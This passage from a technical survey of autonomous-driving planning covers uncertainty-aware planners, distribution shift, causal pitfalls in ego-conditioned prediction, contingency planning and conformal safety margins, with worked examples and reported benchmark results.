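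In the earlier cut-in example, keeping speed has a cost of 100 if the neighbour cuts in and 0 otherwise, while gentle braking has a cost of 5 if the neighbour cuts in and 2 otherwise. Suppose three models give cut-in probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.03. The table shows the expected cost of each action under each model.

| Ego plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
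| Keep speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Brake gently | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.05 | 2.09 |

A planner keeps its speed if it averages the models' estimates, but brakes if it judges each plan by its worst case. A compromise is to penalize disagreement by adding $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the estimates to their average. The standard deviation is 1.08 for keeping speed and 0.03 for braking, so the planner brakes if $\lambda$ is above about 0.5.

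The worst-case rule can choose braking when keeping speed would be better. If the true probability is 0.01, braking has an expected cost of 2.03, compared with 1 for keeping speed. If it is 0.03, the expected cost of braking is 0.91 lower than that of keeping speed. The rule also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, because a larger ensemble is more likely to contain a model with a high estimate.

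Neither rule helps if all the models make the same error. Suppose the neighbour's lane ends at a temporary barrier, which none of the models saw in training, and they give probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 when the true value is 0.05. Even under the worst-case rule, the planner keeps speed, because the expected cost appears to be 0.2, against 2.01 for the alternative. The true expected costs are 5 and 2.15. Because the models agree closely, the planner can't detect the error by measuring their disagreement.

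### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied these ideas to Deep Imitative Models, which score a trajectory by how likely an expert would be to drive it. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several expert models $q_1,\dots,q_K$ and chooses

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\ \bigoplus_{k=1}^{K}\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal{G}\mid y)\big],$$

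where $y$ is an ego trajectory, $x$ is the observed scene and $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the rule that combines the models' scores. It is the minimum in the worst-case variant and the mean in the averaging variant. The accompanying blog post, OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), includes sample code that starts from a random plan of eight positions and improves it in 20 gradient steps.

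Suppose a road bends more sharply than any in the training data, and three models give these log-likelihoods:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run wide onto the verge | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Cut across the inside kerb | −8 | −1 | −9 | −6 | −9 |
| Follow the bend | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | −3 |

The planner would run onto the verge using model 1 alone and cross the kerb using model 2 alone. Both RIP variants follow the bend. Even the averaging variant is fairly pessimistic, because it averages log-likelihoods, so one very low value can outweigh a high one. Averaging the likelihoods themselves would favour running wide, by 0.12 to 0.08.

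To test the method, the team built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA routes with features missing from the training town, such as hills, roundabouts and turns that aren't right-angled. Every method learned from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in that one town. The table gives success rates, meaning the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Method | Unusual turns (70 trials) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) | Busy town (110) |
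|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with route commands | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Deep Imitative Models (one model) | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, best case | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| RIP, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| RIP, worst case | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

The best-case row shows a deliberately optimistic baseline that rates each plan by the highest score any model gives it. It differs from RIP only in how it combines the scores, yet it succeeded in 3 of 50 roundabout trials, compared with 21 for the worst-case variant. This is good evidence that the optimistic planner was exploiting errors in individual models. The results don't show whether averaging or worst-case scoring is better, since each was ahead on two of the four sets and the standard errors were as large as 23 points.

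Filos and colleagues conclude that RIP consistently beats the other methods, but their full results include exceptions. In the busy town, a policy with direct access to the simulator's internal state succeeded in 65.5% of trials, one percentage point more than the better RIP variant, though it almost never succeeded on the other three sets. On unusual turns, the averaging variant committed more infractions per kilometre than the single model, although both rates were very uncertain.

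The tests also show how much a robustness result depends on the kind of novelty. Deep Imitative Models completed nearly all routes in an earlier benchmark that moved them from one CARLA town to another, but only one in five at roundabouts. RIP doesn't forecast other road users, so most of CARNOVEL tests whether its model of the expert works on unfamiliar road shapes. A traffic prediction model might fail in other ways.

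The team also tried replacing the gradient search with a library of 64 typical expert trajectories. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but wasn't useful in unfamiliar ones. A small library gives the planner fewer errors to exploit, but it may contain no trajectory that fits a roundabout.

### UMBRELLA: several futures as well as several models

RIP's ensemble addresses epistemic uncertainty about what an expert would do. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) combines an ensemble with a model of how traffic might develop, so it also represents the aleatoric uncertainty in other drivers' behaviour.

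In each cycle, the planner simulates a batch of drives. A cloned policy proposes an ego action, and the planner adds noise so that the proposals differ. The dynamics model takes the scene, the action and a random vector $z$, and predicts the next scene. Different values of $z$ give different futures for the same action, so a neighbouring car may cut in under one value and stay in its lane under another. The planner repeats this for several steps and adds up the predicted rewards. A learned value function then estimates the reward beyond the last step, but like any value function learned offline, it can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

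The planner combines the imagined drives by a return-weighted average of their actions:

$$a_t=\frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}\,a_t^{(n)}}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}},$$

where $R_n$ is the estimated total reward of drive $n$, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the best drives dominate. With returns of 10, 9 and 5 and $\kappa=1$, the weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. One overestimated drive among many good ones therefore has less influence than it would if the planner simply took the best. But averaging can also produce a bad plan from two good ones. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right score equally well, their average drives straight at it.

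Drawing proposals from a cloned policy also limits how much the planner can exploit errors in the prediction model, because the added noise moves the proposals only a short way from human driving. For the same reason, the planner is unlikely to find a manoeuvre that the recorded drivers rarely used.

UMBRELLA also penalises predicted states about which its ensemble is uncertain. The random vector lets the model predict several futures for the same action, whereas a deterministic model predicts only one. If a neighbouring car has a 50% chance of cutting in, a deterministic model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting that the car will straddle the lane marking, where it would spend little time whether or not it cut in.

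A learned traffic model can also be useful during training, even if no planner uses it on the road. MPUR trains a policy network inside such a model and penalises actions that lead to states where the model's predictions are uncertain. This avoids having to run a search while driving.

Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2023) followed up their work on UMBRELLA with a robotics journal paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*. They keep the stochastic model conditioned on the ego vehicle's actions and claim state-of-the-art performance in simulation and on a public dataset.

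### Steering back to familiar states

A planner can also treat familiarity as the goal. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, combined behaviour cloning with a planner whose only task is to bring the system back to states the expert visited. In the simplest version, the reward for a predicted state $s$ is

$$r(s)=-\min_{s_e\in\mathcal{D}}\lVert s-s_e\rVert_2,$$

the negative distance to the nearest state in the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. Other versions use the disagreement between cloned policies or between dynamics models. At each step the planner samples 4,000 short action sequences around the cloned policies' suggestions, predicts their results and carries out the first action of the best one. Nothing in the reward refers to the task, so the cloned policies have to supply the direction. Without them, the success rate was zero.

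The tests used simulated robot arms and 200 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to put a can in a bin. When the arm started from positions like those in the demonstrations, the planner did about as well as an ensemble of cloned policies. When the spread of starting positions was five times as wide, the planner's success rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. The planner also retried after a failed grasp, whereas the cloned policy continued as though the arm held the object.

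This approach could help with policy-induced shift, since a car half a metre off its usual line is close to a familiar state. It helps less with novel-scene shift, because at an unfamiliar type of junction there may be no familiar state within reach. Distance from a familiar state is also a poor measure of danger, since half a metre matters little on an empty road but is dangerous if it puts the car across the centre line. Even when the ego vehicle can return to its usual position, it can't return the surrounding traffic to a familiar arrangement.

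### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

Instead of planning through a scene that the model handles badly, a system could detect the problem and hand over control or use another model. Filos and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by the variance of the ensemble's scores for a plan,

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the example of the sharp bend, the variance is 12.7 for each of the bad plans and 0.2 for following the bend. The team collected 50 crashes for each method and checked that method's measure four seconds before impact. They found that RIP's variance was useful as a warning, but the likelihood from a single model was not. A single model can give a bad plan a high likelihood, and there is no second model to compare it with.

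An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert whenever the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's trajectory, and the system updates its models with the new example. In the tests the expert was CARLA's autopilot, and success rates on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. OATML lists as open problems the many examples the method needs, the risk that it forgets what it learned earlier, and the time it takes to run several models in an emergency.

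The choice of threshold matters a lot because crashes are rare. Suppose one four-second interval in 10,000 leads to a crash, and a detector flags 90% of such intervals but also 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about nine false alarms per hour, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. AdaRIP sets its threshold to achieve a chosen rate of missed warnings, which doesn't by itself limit the number of false alarms.

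Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, tested whether a system can use ensemble disagreement to decide when to switch to a simpler forecast. They trained MTR, a leading motion prediction network, on one public driving dataset and tested it on another. The simpler forecast assumed that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. The table gives the average error in metres, measured on the closest trajectory when a model predicts several.

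| Forecast | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch when three MTR models disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switch chosen by a trained network | 3.05 | 4.41 |

When MTR trained and tested on the same dataset, its error was 0.41 metres on Argoverse and 0.75 metres on Waymo. Moving to a new dataset made its error many times larger, and on Argoverse it did worse than a straight-line prediction. Switching based on ensemble disagreement did worse than the better of the two simple options in both directions of transfer. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which option was better, so the switch still gives some protection against choosing the worse one. But it is a poor detector, and Li and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's uncertainty estimate was too noisy.

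The trained network did better. It learned to rank MTR's forecast against the constant-velocity one by comparing both with what the vehicle did. The comparisons included bad forecasts from early in MTR's training, which gave the network examples of how a learned forecast goes wrong. But a switch can't be more accurate than the better of its two forecasts, so the remaining error was still about six to seven times the error without a shift.

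These were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether a car would drive better with the switch. Compared with MTR alone, the switch reduced the error by 57% over eight seconds but by only 4% for the next time step. A planner that replans ten times a second would gain less than the 57% figure suggests, except when it has to commit to a manoeuvre early.

### Adapting the model to a new city

If a shift will last, as when a fleet moves to another city, engineers can retrain the model on local data. Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRD* with DTPP, the planner that makes a separate forecast for each candidate plan. They trained it on right-hand traffic in Boston and Pittsburgh, then adapted it to left-hand traffic in Singapore with about 33,000 local examples.

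Ordinary fine-tuning on new data can overwrite what the model learned before. LoRD adds a small correction to the original network's output $y$, giving $\hat{y}=y+BAz$, where $z$ is the encoded scene and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. If $z$ and $y$ each had 256 numbers, a full correction matrix would need 65,536 weights, while two matrices of rank 4 would need 2,048. The correction starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. In DTPP, LoRD corrects the predicted trajectories of other road users.

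The table shows open-loop error in Singapore and closed-loop nuPlan scores out of 100, each from 80 scenarios. The extra measures are training penalties for collisions and slow progress, and a procedure that sometimes hides the car's own past motion.

| Model | Singapore error (m) | Singapore, log replay | Singapore, reactive | Boston and Pittsburgh, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DTPP | 3.32 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
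| Fine-tuned | 2.53 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRD | 2.42 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned, extra measures | 2.54 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRD, extra measures | 2.54 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.7 |

After fine-tuning on Singapore data, the planner's trajectories were more like those of Singapore's drivers, but it drove worse there, and its score in the original cities fell by 22 points. The team suggests that the Singapore recordings are too easy, with fewer vehicles, lower speeds and larger gaps. In a nearly empty scene, the car's own past motion predicts its next move well, so the model can learn to ignore other traffic. The same kind of shortcut causes the inertia problem. In one test, the fine-tuned planner failed to allow for a slow vehicle ahead and hit it from behind.

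LoRD helped only when combined with the extra measures. The combined version beat the original planner by 1.9 points in log replay and 5.9 in reactive traffic. The paper's headline gain of 9.93% is relative to the plain fine-tuned model, which did worse than no adaptation. The smaller differences are uncertain because the scores come from 80 scenarios and the paper doesn't report how they varied between training runs. Mixing some of the original data into the fine-tuning also reduced forgetting. When LoRD was used without the extra measures, adding this data raised the log-replay score in Boston and Pittsburgh from 55.7 to 71.8.

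Diehl and colleagues ran the same tests on a network with DTPP's scene encoder but no planner. Before adaptation, this network scored 10.5 in Singapore with log replay, compared with 74.0 for DTPP. It also scored only about 14 in Boston and Pittsburgh, so the new city explains little of the gap. The team cites compounding errors and the small training set, which was about 11% of the data used to train a similar published policy. DTPP's candidates follow the lanes, so DTPP is less likely to leave the road in any city.

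## When other drivers respond to the plan

Retraining can improve a model's forecasts of what drivers in a new city usually do. A planner also needs to predict how those drivers will respond to the car's own manoeuvres, and a driving log contains much less evidence about that.

An ego vehicle may have to merge into a slow queue where every gap is slightly too short. If its planner treats the forecast as fixed, it finds no usable gap in any planning cycle. The vehicle waits at the end of the slip road, although many drivers would make room if it began to move over. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, use the robotics term "frozen robot problem" for this kind of excessive caution.

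Ego-conditioned prediction should help, because it makes a separate forecast for each plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" However, these forecasts could make the planner too aggressive. If drivers in the log nearly always braked for a merging car, the model will predict braking, and the planner may force its way in front of a driver who doesn't brake.

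### Conditioning on an action and forcing it

Take 100 recorded merges in which the other driver either yields or keeps going, and the recorded car either goes or waits:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded car goes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Recorded car waits | 5 | 45 | 50 |

When the recorded car went, the other driver yielded in 45 of 50 cases, so an accurate ego-conditioned model predicts a 90% chance of yielding for the plan "go". But perhaps the other driver decided first, and the recorded car's driver went after seeing room. If so, the other driver's decision doesn't depend on the ego vehicle, and other drivers will yield only 50% of the time if a planner forces every merge.

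Suppose the planner assigns a cost of 20 to waiting, 0 to going if the other driver yields, and 100 to going if the other driver doesn't. With the 90% forecast, the expected cost of going is 10, so the planner goes, even though the true expected cost of going is 50.

To write the two quantities formally, let $s$ be the recorded scene, $a$ the ego plan, $y$ the other driver's motion and $u$ the other driver's intention, which the log doesn't contain. Conditioning on the plan gives

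$$p(y\mid s,a)=\sum_u p(y\mid s,a,u)\,p(u\mid s,a),$$

while forcing the plan, written $do(a)$ in the theory of causality, gives

$$p(y\mid s,do(a))=\sum_u p(y\mid s,a,u)\,p(u\mid s).$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. A human's decision to go is evidence about the other driver's intention, so the chance that the other driver intends to yield is 90% under $p(u\mid s,a)$. A planner's decision to go is not evidence about that intention, so the chance stays at 50%. The earlier description of response shift assumed that $p(y\mid s,a)$ stays the same when the ego policy changes, which is true only if $s$ contains everything that influenced both drivers.

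The same table would also result if the recorded cars moved first and the other drivers reacted, yielding to 90% of those that went and 10% of those that waited. In that case, forcing the merge would work 90% of the time. More recordings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. The timing of each car's movements helps, but a driver can decide to yield before their car visibly slows, and the merging driver may have seen a wave that the sensors missed.

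Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that claims about untried actions need explicit causal assumptions. They suggest supporting these with interactive simulation, controlled or natural experiments, or learned models of how people respond. In the merge example, a controlled experiment would have the car go or wait at random. This would be hard to justify on a public road in tight gaps, where it matters most to know how other drivers would respond.

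### Forecasts that use the end of the plan too early

A model can confuse conditioning with forcing even if the log records everything relevant. An ego-conditioned model often receives the whole ego plan $a_{1:T}$ at once. Its forecast for step $t$ can then depend on what the ego vehicle does later:

$$p(y_{1:T}\mid s,a_{1:T})=\prod_t p(y_t\mid s,y_{<t},a_{1:T}).$$

Real drivers can react only to what has already happened. If no hidden cause influences both cars, the distribution under a forced plan is

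$$p(y_{1:T}\mid s,do(a_{1:T}))=\prod_t p(y_t\mid s,y_{<t},a_{<t}).$$

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) illustrates the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. A simulated human drives one at 8 m/s and a robot drives the other at 5 m/s. Both normally follow a noisy version of the Intelligent Driver Model, in which the car due to arrive later gives way. The robot then plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s, which would bring it to the meeting point in 1.75 seconds, about an eighth of a second before the human's car would arrive if it kept its initial speed.

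Under the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. The robot's normal driving model rarely has it accelerate so hard unless the other car has already slowed down, so the acceleration is evidence of yielding. But when Tang and colleagues made the robot follow the plan regardless of what the human did, the human's car sometimes kept going. Even when it yielded, it began braking much later than the conditional distribution predicted.

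An open-loop test tends to favour the wrong model. The end of the ego vehicle's logged trajectory contains information about what the other driver did earlier, so a model that uses it predicts the recording better. To detect such a model, Tang and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They split the ego vehicle's future into segments and reveal them to the model in every possible order. A segment's Shapley value is the average improvement in the forecast when the model receives it. For a forecast of the first two seconds, any later segment should have a value of zero.

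*Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction* (Tang, 2022) reports results for the prediction model Trajectron++ on nuScenes. The table shows how much each segment reduced the error in the predicted position at two seconds. In the restricted version, Tang blocked the input through which later parts of the plan could affect earlier forecasts.

| Segment of the ego vehicle's future | Original model (m) | Restricted model (m) |
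|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.011 | 0.000 |

About 40% of the original model's benefit came from parts of the plan that the other driver could not yet have seen. The amounts were only centimetres on average but varied widely between scenes. Tang notes that strongly interactive scenes are a small share of traffic. Blocking the input hardly changed the usual displacement errors. However, knowing the ego vehicle's future improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% in the original model and 4.8% in the restricted one, so a benchmark using this score would rank the faulty model higher. Tang proposes that benchmarks admit only models whose later segments have Shapley values near zero. The study didn't test whether the fault made a planner drive worse.

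DTPP already has this restriction, but the restriction doesn't remove the effect of a hidden cause such as the wave. It also doesn't make the model accurate for plans that humans never tried, so Tang recommends adding a detector for unfamiliar plans.

A model can also err in the other direction by ignoring interaction. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used Shapley values to study which inputs trajectory predictors rely on. On popular datasets, existing models made no real use of information about neighbouring road users, contrary to their designers' claims. They did use it on SportVU, a basketball dataset in which players constantly react to one another. A planner that queries a model that ignores neighbours would get nearly the same forecast for every plan, so the car would again wait at the end of the slip road.

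### Optimism bias

Some planners choose the ego vehicle's actions and the traffic's responses as one sequence. This creates an optimism bias even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, whereas model exploitation depends on errors in the model.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give a minimal example with two actions. Action 1 leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 leads to 6 or 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 5, so action 2 is better, and its worst outcome is better too. But a search for the best complete sequence solves

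$$\max_a\max_y R(a,y),$$

where $R$ is the total reward, and picks action 1 because one of its outcomes earns 10. The agent controls $a$ but not $y$, so the second maximum treats luck as if it were a choice. In traffic, the search would select a merge in which the other driver happens to brake.

Two offline reinforcement learning methods built on Transformers have this problem. Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence, and searches for the continuation with the highest return. Decision Transformer takes a target return as input and outputs the action associated with that return in the data. If the target is 10, it must choose action 1, since only that action ever earned 10. This is the merge problem, except that the method conditions on a good outcome.

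Villaflor and colleagues' remedy, SPLT Transformer, trains separate models for the ego policy and for the world's response. Each has a hidden code of up to four binary digits, which stays fixed over the planning horizon. One policy code might stand for following closely and another for keeping a distance, while the world codes might distinguish a lead car that brakes from one that speeds up. The planner simulates every combination, at most $16\times16=256$, and selects

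$$\max_i\min_j \hat R_{ij},$$

where $\hat R_{ij}$ is the predicted return of ego behaviour $i$ under response $j$. It carries out the first action and repeats the search at the next step.

The planner pairs every ego behaviour with every response, so it considers "go" together with "the other driver keeps going", even if the two rarely occur together in the log. The model had few examples of such pairs, so its predictions for them may be poor.

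The first test is a car-following task in which the lead car brakes hard in half the trials and speeds away in the rest, with no earlier sign of which it will do. The ego car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The other two tests run in the CARLA simulator and take vehicle positions and traffic light states directly from it. The second test, NoCrash, uses one town for training and dense traffic in another for testing. The third is a modified version of the CARLA leaderboard. Figures are averages over three training runs.

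| Method | Car-following return | Car-following success (%) | NoCrash success (%) | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100 | 89.0 | 55.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return as target | 28.5 | 50 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100 | 96.0 | 70.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100 | 95.3 | 51.7 |
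| Implicit Q-learning | not tested | not tested | 99.0 | 66.5 |

The car-following task shows the bias. Decision Transformer with the highest target return crashed every time the lead car braked. Trajectory Transformer's default search discards unlikely sequences, which kept it safe but made it little better than behavior cloning. Relaxing that filter raised its return to 67.3 but lowered its success rate to 92%. SPLT nearly matched the return of 78.6 achieved by the best controller that had supplied the training data.

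The CARLA results give weaker support. On NoCrash, SPLT's lead over cloning is one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs, though SPLT also drove about 8% faster. Implicit Q-learning did better on NoCrash without planning. Its Q-function averages over what followed each recorded action, so it should be less prone to overvaluing actions that succeeded by luck. On the leaderboard, Decision Transformer with a tuned target scored slightly higher than SPLT, but finding that target requires testing in the environment. Standard deviations on the leaderboard ranged from 4 to 13 points.

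Planning for the worst response can also make the car overly cautious again. The rule doesn't weight responses by probability, so a 0.1% chance that a neighbour cuts in counts as much as a 50% chance, provided that the model represents it. In the car-following task, the bad outcome happened half the time, which suits a worst-case rule.

### One first move, several continuations

A planner can avoid both extremes if it plans to react. Rhinehart and colleagues use the example of turning left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right. The oncoming driver may or may not yield. The ego vehicle can wait outside the junction, turn immediately, or edge in and see what the other driver does. With illustrative costs:

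| Ego plan | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going | Expected cost if yielding has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn immediately | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Edge in, then turn | 2 | 100 | 51 |
| Edge in, then wait | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Edge in, then turn only if the other driver yields | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |

A planner that must commit to one trajectory waits outside, at a cost of 10. A planner that picks the best joint outcome turns immediately. The last row is a contingency plan, which has one shared first move and a different continuation for each response. In general, a planner of this kind solves

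$$\min_{a_0}\sum_k p_k(a_0)\,\min_{\tau_k}J(a_0,\tau_k,\hat y_k),$$

where $a_0$ is the first move and $\tau_k$ is the continuation if the traffic responds with $\hat y_k$. The inner minimum comes after the sum, so the planner can choose each continuation to suit the response. DTPP's tree also branches after the first three seconds, but it has only one predicted future per plan, so its branches are alternative ego plans and not reactions to different responses.

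Replanning frequently, even ten times a second, doesn't produce the same behaviour. A planner that considers only fixed trajectories rates edging in at 11 or 51, so it never makes the move that would show whether the other driver will yield, and it waits outside until the junction is clear.

The model must also capture how the first move affects other drivers, who may be more willing to yield once they see a car edging in. If a model left this out and put the probability of yielding at 0.1, the contingency plan would have a cost of 10.1 and the planner would stay outside. Rhinehart and colleagues call a planner "passively contingent" if it reacts to others but doesn't account for its own influence on them.

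Choosing when the continuations in a single-fork tree should separate is also difficult. If they separate too early, the plan relies on information the planner won't yet have. If they separate too late, the shared part of the plan has to be safe for every response, which makes the planner overly cautious again. Adding more forks makes the tree grow quickly, since three possible responses at each of four moments give 81 branches.

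Rhinehart and colleagues avoid choosing a fork by planning a policy. Their network predicts each road user's next position from everyone's past positions and a random vector. To plan, they hold the network fixed and choose the ego vehicle's vectors $z^r_1,\dots,z^r_T$, while sampling those of the other drivers. The ego vehicle's position at each step is then

$$x^r_t=\pi^r(x_{<t},o;z^r_t),$$

where $o$ is the initial observation and $x_{<t}$ includes the other cars' earlier positions. One set of vectors therefore describes a whole family of trajectories, because the ego vehicle's path changes if the other driver brakes. The planner adjusts the vectors to make the resulting behaviour likely under the model and to reach the goal, on average over the other drivers' sampled behaviour.

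The team tested this in CARLA on a left turn, overtaking and a right turn, with 30 trials of each at locations not used in training. The first number in each cell is the number of trials in which the car reached its goal. The second is the number in which it reached its goal as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Imitative Models (ego vehicle only) | 30 / 16 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 2 |
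| One fixed trajectory | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Best joint trajectory | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Contingency planner | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |

The fixed-trajectory planner always arrived, but never as quickly as an expert. The joint planner had a near-collision whenever the other driver did not yield. The joint and contingency planners used the same trained network, so the difference in their results comes from the planning rule.

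However, the experiment's setup favoured the learned model. Scripts controlled both cars in the training data, and the ego vehicle's script sometimes completed the manoeuvre even when the other car had not yielded. The data therefore included forced merges and their results, which ordinary driving logs lack. The other driver also had only a few scripted responses.

Contingent behaviour doesn't require an explicit plan either, because a policy that observes the other car at every step can learn to react to it. On the left turn, a policy that was trained by trial and error and controlled only acceleration reached a 100% success rate after many collisions during training. When it also had to steer and brake, its success rate didn't exceed 60%.

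### Safety margins when the planner changes the traffic

Other drivers respond to what a planner does even if the planner never models their responses. For example, they may cut in when it leaves larger gaps. The prediction model's past error rate may then no longer apply.

Conformal prediction is a common way to turn past errors into a safety margin. An engineer runs the prediction model on $n$ recorded trajectories that it didn't train on, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes $C$, the error at position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$. With 99 recordings and $\delta=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner stays at least 1.2 metres from each predicted position. The next error will fall within $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any model and any error distribution.

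The guarantee requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It also holds only on average across scenes. For example, if 95% of scenes are ordinary and 5% are interactive, overall coverage is still 90% when the circle is large enough in 94% of the ordinary scenes but only 14% of the interactive ones.

A planner that influences traffic violates the exchangeability assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem. Changing the policy changes how people behave, so the engineer needs new recordings. These give a different margin, which changes the policy again.

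One response is to widen the circle in advance. Suppose the engineer can limit how far the new behaviour may differ from the recorded behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ and a circle covers a share $\beta$ of the recorded errors, the share $z$ of new errors that it covers must satisfy

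$$z\log\frac{z}{\beta}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\le\varepsilon.$$

To keep 90% coverage with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the engineer must use about the 97th percentile of the recorded errors instead of the 90th. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the engineer must use about the 99.4th percentile and needs at least about 180 recordings to set a finite margin. These figures leave out a small correction for sample size. If drivers react in a way that has zero probability in the recorded distribution, the divergence is infinite and no margin is large enough.

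*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) widens the region only for vehicles whose behaviour is an outlier compared with the training data. When the planner detects such a vehicle, it estimates the size of the shift while driving and enlarges that vehicle's region accordingly. Prashar reports safer and less conservative driving in BITS, a traffic simulator with learned road users. The guarantee depends on the divergence bound being correct, which is difficult to ensure from a few seconds of unusual behaviour.

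Wider margins also make the merge harder. Suppose the gap between two cars is 12 metres and the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long. A 3-metre margin at each end leaves 6 metres, which is enough, but a 4-metre margin leaves only 4 metres, so the planner waits.

Another approach is to recalibrate repeatedly. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" for the change that a cautious planner causes in the drivers around it. The method runs the planner, measures the new prediction errors, updates the margin and repeats. As a simplified example, suppose a margin of $C$ metres changes other drivers' behaviour so that the planner needs a margin of $0.6+0.5C$ metres. Starting from 1 metre, the margin becomes 1.1, then 1.15, and settles at 1.2. If each extra metre instead raised the required margin by more than a metre, the process would never settle. Binny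 derives conditions under which the real procedure converges, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations with only two or three interacting agents.

*Iterative Policy Updates* also works in rounds, but adds robust conformal prediction to allow for the shift that a new policy causes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to more kinds of change, including changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and how road users affect one another. It calibrates on a nominal distribution and plans for an unknown one, so its margins are also only as reliable as the assumed limit on how far the new traffic can differ from the nominal distribution.

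## Closed-loop tests of whether prediction improves planning

In closed-loop tests, mostly on nuPlan, researchers have found a much weaker link between forecast accuracy and driving performance than designers of planner-based systems assume.

### Matching the recording and driving well

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues showed that how closely a planner matches recorded driving does not reliably indicate how well it drives. They gave each planner two kinds of score out of 100. The open-loop score compares an eight-second ego plan with the human driver's recorded path, and is zero for any scenario where the error is too large. The closed-loop score is nuPlan's standard score for 15 seconds of simulated driving. Their test set, Val14, which many later papers adopted, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian.

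| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, log replay | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, ignores other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, without the car's own speed as input | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |

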